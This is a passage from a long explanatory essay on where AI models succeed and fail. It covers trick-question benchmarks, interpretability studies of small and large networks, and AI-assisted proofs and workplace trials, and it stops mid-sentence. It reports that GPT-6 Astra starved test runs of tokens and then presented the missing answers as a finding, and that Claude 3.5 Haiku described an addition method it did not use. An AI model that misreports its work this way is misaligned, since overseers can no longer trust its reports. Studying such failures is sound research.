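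People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team discarded any question that more than one of them missed. On the remaining questions, 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on one attempt, but the models' scores include the variants, which people didn't answer. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure for sixteen attempts.

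The models differ from people in where they fail. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the models tended to do better on the types where people did worse. The contrast between logical deduction (easier for models) and counting objects (easier for people) fits this pattern.

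### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026).

Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On the first attempt, 11 models said "drive", the right answer. Over ten more attempts each, 5 were right every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time, but only because it argued that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than a short drive. It repeated that argument on all ten later attempts and concluded each time that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right on six of the next ten attempts.

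About 20% of the 530 repeated attempts were correct. If every model had had the same 20% chance on each attempt, about six of them would have scored zero and practically none would have scored ten. The models clearly differed, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely, because a model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

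Of 10,000 people asked the same question through a survey platform, 71.5% chose "drive". Some may have tapped one of the two buttons without reading, so the figure may understate how many people could work out the answer. But it shows that many people can answer a question wrongly even when it seems trivial to those who share it.

### Why models say "walk"

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated what drives the answer. They took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d, they computed a score:

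s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. None of the seven did so by ignoring distance. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, but lower:

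s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ between −2.0 and −10.1

The need for the car therefore shifted every model toward driving, but in six of the seven the short distance had a stronger effect toward walking. Those six switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at 100 metres because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

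This result makes it harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't using it. Suppose the short distance adds 6 to a model's score for "walk" and the need for the car subtracts 3. The total of 3 means the model says "walk" about 95% of the time. It then has a 62% chance of never saying "drive" in ten attempts, even though the need for the car affects its answer. Ten failures therefore can't establish Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it.

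A correct answer can mislead as well. A model might say "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be there, or because it always prefers the cautious option. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. They measured selectivity as

S = P(cautious choice | requirement present) − P(cautious choice | requirement absent)

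A model that always makes the cautious choice has a selectivity of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time the requirement was present, but it also made the cautious choice 18% of the time when the requirement was absent, so its selectivity was about 0.82. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, but that score is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the checkers mostly agreed. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.88, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61.

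Most of these models rarely missed a requirement, except when it concerned an object that had to be at the destination. Across the ten models, 73% of answers to those questions were right, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, only 46% of their answers were "drive". The tests took place in July 2026 and did not include the newest leading models.

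### Noticing a problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) offers the most direct evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. Each of its 1,145 requests rests on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases. As with Humanity's First Exam, the researchers selected requests that had made a model fail, so the results don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests.

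Models sometimes pointed out the problem and then did the task anyway. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the impossible premise again, either revealing the problem or asking a neutral question about the premise alone. Over 90% of the answers were correct. The models also did well on the neutral question, which is the better test because revealing the problem gives away most of the answer.

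But in all these cases, the model had already shown the relevant knowledge. They made up 13% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. In another 41%, it completed the task without mentioning the problem. Wu and colleagues did not ask again about that larger group, so their conclusion that the knowledge is generally present goes beyond what this experiment shows.

They also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved the scores of the two models they tried it on. But every request in their test was impossible, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would have earned a perfect score. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models using their paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by just 0.04. The instructions may sometimes bring out real knowledge, but accuracy on trick questions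 alone can't show whether they do.

### Two broader tests

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the car wash question to 100 brainteasers of 20 types. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when the boat needs repairing, and another asks whether to search online for help when the internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best of the eight Claude and GPT models tested. It was right on 80.3% of attempts and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly every time.

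The paper gives the number of attempts per question as ten but also reports 300 responses per model for the 100 questions, which would mean three attempts each. With either number, errors clustered on particular questions here too. If errors were independent, a model with 80.3% accuracy would answer only 52% of the questions correctly three times in a row and 11% ten times in a row, far below the measured 74.0%. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt and the same ten right on every attempt. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about three points and lowered it on some types of question. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not formally test this, and the car wash survey is a reason not to assume it.

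SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations, does have a small human comparison. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page lists 213 questions with six options each and a score averaged over five attempts. Nine people averaged 83.7%. For a long time no model came close. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, scored 41.7%. By June 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Claude Fable in first place with 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records that by September 8, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human score. On the benchmark's own site, the claim that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out.

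The nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, and differences between people make it wider. Neither the models' three-point lead nor their earlier two-point deficit therefore shows that they are better or worse than people in general. A score averaged over five attempts also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions each time.

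### Missing or unused?

For text questions, most of the evidence suggests that models have the ability to answer correctly but don't always use it. More reasoning removed most of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on rule-following questions, and even weak models sometimes worked out the right answer and then wrote a wrong one. The car wash experiments show an intermediate case, in which a model takes a requirement into account but gives it too little weight. For pictures, the evidence points to gaps in ability that remain after repeated attempts and more reasoning. These gaps are too narrow to be the lack of a whole skill such as counting, and nobody has yet identified what the pictures that models get wrong have in common.

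The remedy depends on whether the errors vary between attempts. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each independent attempt, a majority vote over five attempts is right 94% of the time. Voting would hardly help GPT-6.2 Astra, because it gets the same few questions wrong every time. Asking another company's model is a better check, but it still isn't safe, because 15 of 18 models can fail on the same picture or sentence.

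## What the inside of a network shows

A network that has learned the rules of a domain can be hard to tell apart from one that hasn't. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it can make an illegal move only after a column fills up.

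Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model may lack the relevant knowledge or have it and fail to use it. Researchers can get some indication of which by repeating the question and testing under better conditions, but they have to examine the network itself for more direct evidence.

### Probes and edits

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. To find out what information activations carry, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from them, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. A powerful probe might compute the fact itself even if the activations don't already encode it, so researchers repeat the test on an untrained network for comparison.

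A network can also carry information that it never uses. To test whether it uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. They may delete some of the activations, replace them with activations from another input, or shift them toward a different value.

These methods work best when researchers know what they are looking for. Many therefore train small networks on a sum, a game or a map whose structure is fully known, and compare what the network has learned with that structure.

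### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the complete method of one such network. It had a single layer and learned to add modulo 113, which means that totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, as hours do at 12. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It adds a and b in four steps:

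1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It adds the angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Going past a full turn leads back to the start, just as modular addition requires.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
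4. It does all this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

One circle would not be reliable, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the combined score rules it out.

The researchers confirmed this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

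During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. It developed the circular method over the next 8,000 passes, while its performance on new sums stayed poor. It then lost its memorised answers, because training penalised large parameters, and its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Someone who tested it just before the jump would have concluded that it had only memorised the examples, although the general method was already in place.

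The method is general only for numbers up to 112, because the network cannot represent larger ones. But it shows that training on examples can produce an exact procedure that nobody wrote.

### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data contained no boards or rules. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of the opening moves, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

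A probe could read the contents of a square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model then predicted almost exactly the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on that board. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so they can't have merely triggered the memory of another game.

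A simpler kind of probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had misread at least a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it had been trained to detect the wrong categories. The network records discs as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. The simpler probe works when it is trained to tell "mine" from "yours". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

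Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks would use the board for something new and reached a less favourable conclusion. They took networks that predicted Othello moves and trained them further to write out the position. The resulting boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart, so training on that task does little to teach it the difference.

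These results conflict less than they seem to. Even an error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board. A network's representation can be good enough to guide its moves but unreliable for answering other questions about the position.

### A taxi that loses its place

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" and "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But it handled detours poorly, whereas a driver with a map would plan a new route from the next corner. When the researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%.

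A further test compared routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination ahead. The same onward routes are open after each, so a network that correctly tracks its location should treat them alike. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, this network scored 0.10, and another trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the second network's routes, which included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain the result, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map was much closer to the real one.

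Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the wandering network. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. They also tested individual streets by activating the pattern for one intersection and giving the network a move. For 77% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most.

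The errors arose because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as patterns across the same 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so this correction removes only part of the weakness.

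In the network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections by the same standard. So this network did have a poor map, despite its near-perfect directions, while the network whose routes had produced the strange drawing had a good one. Of the three explanations, shallow competence fits the first network, and a sound ability used unreliably fits the second.

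The main difference seems to be the training data. A third network, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, had the same design and size as the wandering one, but its map was also poor. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random wanderings cover the streets in many combinations. The wandering network also trained on about three times as many rides, so variety may not be the whole cause. Similarly, in Othello, the model trained on random games played almost perfectly after researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed immediately.

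### Ellipses or forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were nearly perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.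 The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed much of the failure on how the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and even after training its internal map of space was too rough to give the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

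Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates and added some noise during training. When a network could see 100 earlier positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could see only two, the pattern reversed. There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

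r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network with only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the next one. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse instead, and this also gave better predictions.

An ellipse is a correct and general description of an orbit, so a network can have a genuine world model without having Newton's. Such a network lacks the part of Newton's theory that carries over to other problems, because predicting orbits didn't require it. Liu and colleagues' success is also limited, because the central body's gravitational pull was the same in all their simulations and the networks could not learn how force depends on mass. The researchers relied on probes and did not edit the activations to check that the networks used the force to make their predictions.

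### Failing the easiest puzzle

In September 2026, the science writer Aatish Bhatia built a small system that shows both success and failure. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a language model trained to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid with one empty square until they are in order. An ordinary program solved a million randomly scrambled puzzles. Bhatia wrote out each one as 16 tokens for the starting board, followed by the tile moved at each step and a final token meaning "solved". The model learned to predict the next token.

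The model then solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. In 2,996 of 3,000 cases it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model couldn't have memorised them. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

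Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include no such starting board. Yet every training solution ended by passing through a board one move from solved. The model had therefore been trained on such positions a million times, but always after a long list of moves and never written out at the beginning. It could finish a puzzle it had worked through, but not one it was given nearly finished, even though a player who pictures the board would see these as the same situation.

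This is the same kind of failure as when a taxi network treats two routes to one corner as if they led to different places. It also shows how widely shallow competence can succeed. The model's method worked on nearly all of ten trillion boards, so a test of random puzzles, however long, would almost certainly have missed the weakness. To find it, a tester would have had to think of trying a puzzle that seemed too easy to include.

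### How language models add

Arithmetic has known procedures, so researchers can look for them in real language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers replaced parts of a model's activity on one problem with activity from another and recorded which replacements changed the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers.

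Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. No single neuron determined that 226 − 68 is 158, but the small effects of many neurons added up to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb rather than a memorised table or a single algorithm.

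*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a more orderly method in three language models, which represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them by a version of the clock method. One of these models, GPT-J, was also among the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied. Both descriptions may be partly right. A neuron that responds to every tenth number looks like a separate rule when examined alone, but it could be one component of a circular method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

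In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together the two paths can give the exact answer, since only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

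The model presumably learned to describe addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add separately, by being trained to predict answers. It describes a correct way to add, but not the one it used. A model's explanation of its reasoning, such as a stated rule for a ConceptARC puzzle, is therefore not reliable evidence of the mechanism. The unusual method does not in itself make the answer less reliable, since reliability depends only on whether the estimate is always close enough for the last digit to determine the sum.

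### Facts learned in one direction

A training experiment can also show how a model stores what it learns, without anyone examining its internals. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and other models on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. GPT-3 could give the right name about 97% of the time when asked questions like who composed the piece, but it almost never answered correctly when asked what Uriah Hawthorne was known for. The model gave the correct description no higher probability than a random one, so learning that A is B had not taught it, even weakly, that B is A.

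GPT-4 showed a similar gap in its knowledge of celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because texts name the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse.

The most likely explanation is the training task. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after the title adjusts the parameters that lead from the title to the name, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the path from the name to the title. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed mathematically in 2024 that this asymmetry arises in simplified versions of the networks. In the same year, Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text with the words or phrases in reverse order.

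The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the parameters and doesn't show that models can't reason about identity. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can usually answer in both directions. A model can also work around the gap, for instance by listing famous actors and recalling the parents of each. People have a milder version of the same weakness and find the alphabet harder to recite backwards than forwards. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a model can state a fact without having stored its obvious consequences.

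### From small networks to large ones

Most of these experiments used networks trained on a single task, which may not be representative of the leading models. A large language model's training data includes many descriptions of how street grids work, while a network trained only on taxi rides has none to draw on. Large models also train on far more varied data, and variety seems to have helped in the taxi and Othello experiments. But a large model has to fit many domains into one set of parameters, and may learn only as much about each as its training rewards.

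Methods that fully explain a small network are hard to apply to a large one. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a network with one layer and one task, and they warned that larger models use many more circuits. The Anthropic team that traced Claude's addition reported in 2025 that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The team writes on its research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

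Neel Nanda, who led the study of the clock network, has since moved his team to a more pragmatic approach, which he explained in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It relies on tasks that are relevant to safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models. Because no method yet gives a full account of a large model, forecasters can't inspect one and list which abilities will prove reliable. They can check particular mechanisms and use small networks to learn which kinds of failure to test for.

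### Can partial rules amount to understanding?

The clock network gives a reason to doubt that a collection of partial rules is the opposite of understanding, as critics often assume. Each of its five circles gives only a partial answer, and the circle with k = 14 barely separates the right answer from one that is wrong by 8. Together, the circles pick out the correct answer for every sum modulo 113. If understanding means having a mechanism that generalises, the network understands addition modulo 113 as well as anything could.

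Whether a collection of rules amounts to understanding depends on whether the rules together cover the whole domain or only the part that was common in training. The rules in Bhatia's model covered scrambled boards but not nearly solved ones. Human knowledge is often patchy as well. Most people multiply by combining memorised facts with a few procedures, and they would still count as understanding multiplication, because they can use the procedures when they haven't memorised the answer. A model without such a fallback can give excellent answers in the cases its rules cover and confident nonsense in the cases they don't.

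How the rules are organised may matter too, especially for learning new tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw almost the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished image. In the bred network, changing a single parameter could open the skull's mouth or close an eye without disturbing the rest. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The paper calls the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled, because the network stored one idea, such as symmetry, in many unconnected pieces.

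They suggested that large models may be fractured in the same way, which would make it harder for them to generalise, create and keep learning. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Training on a single image doesn't require a network to learn which parts of a skull can move, whereas a large model's training data includes many skulls. If the hypothesis holds for large models, two with identical benchmark scores could still differ greatly in how well they adapt to a new task. Testers could check for this by giving both models the same few examples of an unfamiliar task and comparing how far each one generalises from them.

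## New proofs and failed projects outside tests

Nearly every benchmark question has a known answer that a model may have seen in training. Nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so Claude can't have memorised one.

Work outside tests can also require decisions that a benchmark's designer makes in advance, such as what the question is and what counts as a good answer. An employee often has to decide what is worth finding out, what to leave out of the report and when it is good enough to send. During 2026, models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they also produced charts and experiments that a small research group would have sent back for revision.

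### A new code for Unique Games

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which the solver gives each of many points one of k labels. Some pairs of points have a link between them, and each link has a rule that matches the labels one to one, so that a label at one end allows exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the solver can try each label at one point and follow the links to the rest. The trouble starts when a few of the rules have to fail, since the solver doesn't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that for any small ε and δ, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to tell these two kinds of puzzle apart:

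- some labelling satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- no labelling satisfies more than a share δ of the rules

A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that seem to have none. With ε and δ both at 1%, the conjecture means that no fast program could reliably tell a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable, unless all those other problems have fast methods too.

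Many proofs in this field encode each label as a long string of bits that a verifier can check by reading only a few of them. In the standard encoding, called the long code, the string for label i lists the i-th bit of every possible string x of k bits. With three labels, label 2 becomes 00110011, the second bits of 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. A noise test then checks whether a string really encodes one label. It picks a random x, flips each bit with probability ε to get y, and compares the entries for x and y. For a true codeword, they agree with probability 1 − ε. For a string that lists the majority vote of the bits in each x, the probability is lower when k is large:

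P(agree) ≈ 1 − arccos(1 − 2ε)/π

With ε = 1%, the true codeword passes 99% of the time and the majority string passes about 93.6% of the time. Researchers use gaps like this one to prove that a puzzle is hard.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that OpenAI's proof recursively constructs a completely new code with a noise test, which is neither the long code nor a known shorter one. She called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for two basic properties of the noise test, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper.

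A specialist who knew the familiar codes did not recognise this one, which is strong evidence against the view that models succeed only by following surface features of familiar cases. But Moshkovitz wrote on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof, and someone may still trace the code to an older idea. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, so its correctness doesn't depend on her reading.

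Human researchers were getting close to a proof on their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three of them rushed out a milestone result. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT heard on September 11 that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later, he and two graduate students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker version, also using a new kind of code. Since the rumour came before their paper, the model's idea probably didn't come from them.

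The rest of OpenAI's release was of mixed quality. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 after sign errors were found. These 17 make up only 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts Huxiu counted, but that figure covers just the faults found in one day.

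### Search, checking and human direction

Because a computer can check a Lean proof, a model can fail thousands of times and still produce a correct one. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. A list of solved problems therefore doesn't show how often the model fails. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company also tried other major problems without success.

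Search alone can't explain the successes, though. A long proof has so many steps that a model guessing at each one would have practically no chance of finishing, however many attempts it made. The model has to choose steps well enough to give each attempt a small but realistic chance of success, so that the checker can find a correct proof among many attempts.

People also steer the search, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it built on earlier human research to raise the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve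 math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Alpöge announced the proof little more than three months later.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the right setting alone.

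Nobody has a readable version of the proof. When Alpöge tried to produce one, it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. The Lean community did this when it certified the proof.

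An earlier discovery was much easier for people to use. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, which they could do only because the model's answer contained a general idea they could extract.

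Codebreaking has similarly clear goals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to forge. The attack effectively halves the key strength, which cryptographers usually count in bits, so breaking a 128-bit key would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Like the new proofs, the attack can't have come from memory, and other cryptographers could check it.

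Most human mathematics recombines known techniques, so even if the models did only that, it wouldn't support the shallow-competence view. A combination can't hold together over millions of checked steps, or break a scheme that specialists had failed to break, just by resembling earlier proofs. It has to depend on how the techniques work.

### Ordinary work at a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, graders used a list of the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised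 every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still put too much information in a graphic. A human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

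The 65% average would have been higher if it had included work the models could already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a round with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the standard for contractors at analysing a data center. In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

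The 17-point difference shows how much an overall index can miss, but it doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better worker in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poor at software engineering. Epoch's tasks all come from one organisation with its own idea of a good graphic or research question, and the October round had only 11 of them, so the results are best read as a detailed case study of one workplace.

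### Research without an answer key

Epoch also tested whether models can invent something. The experiment in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to devise a new way of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models had never seen it. The score was the share of the human method's improvement that the model's own invention achieved:

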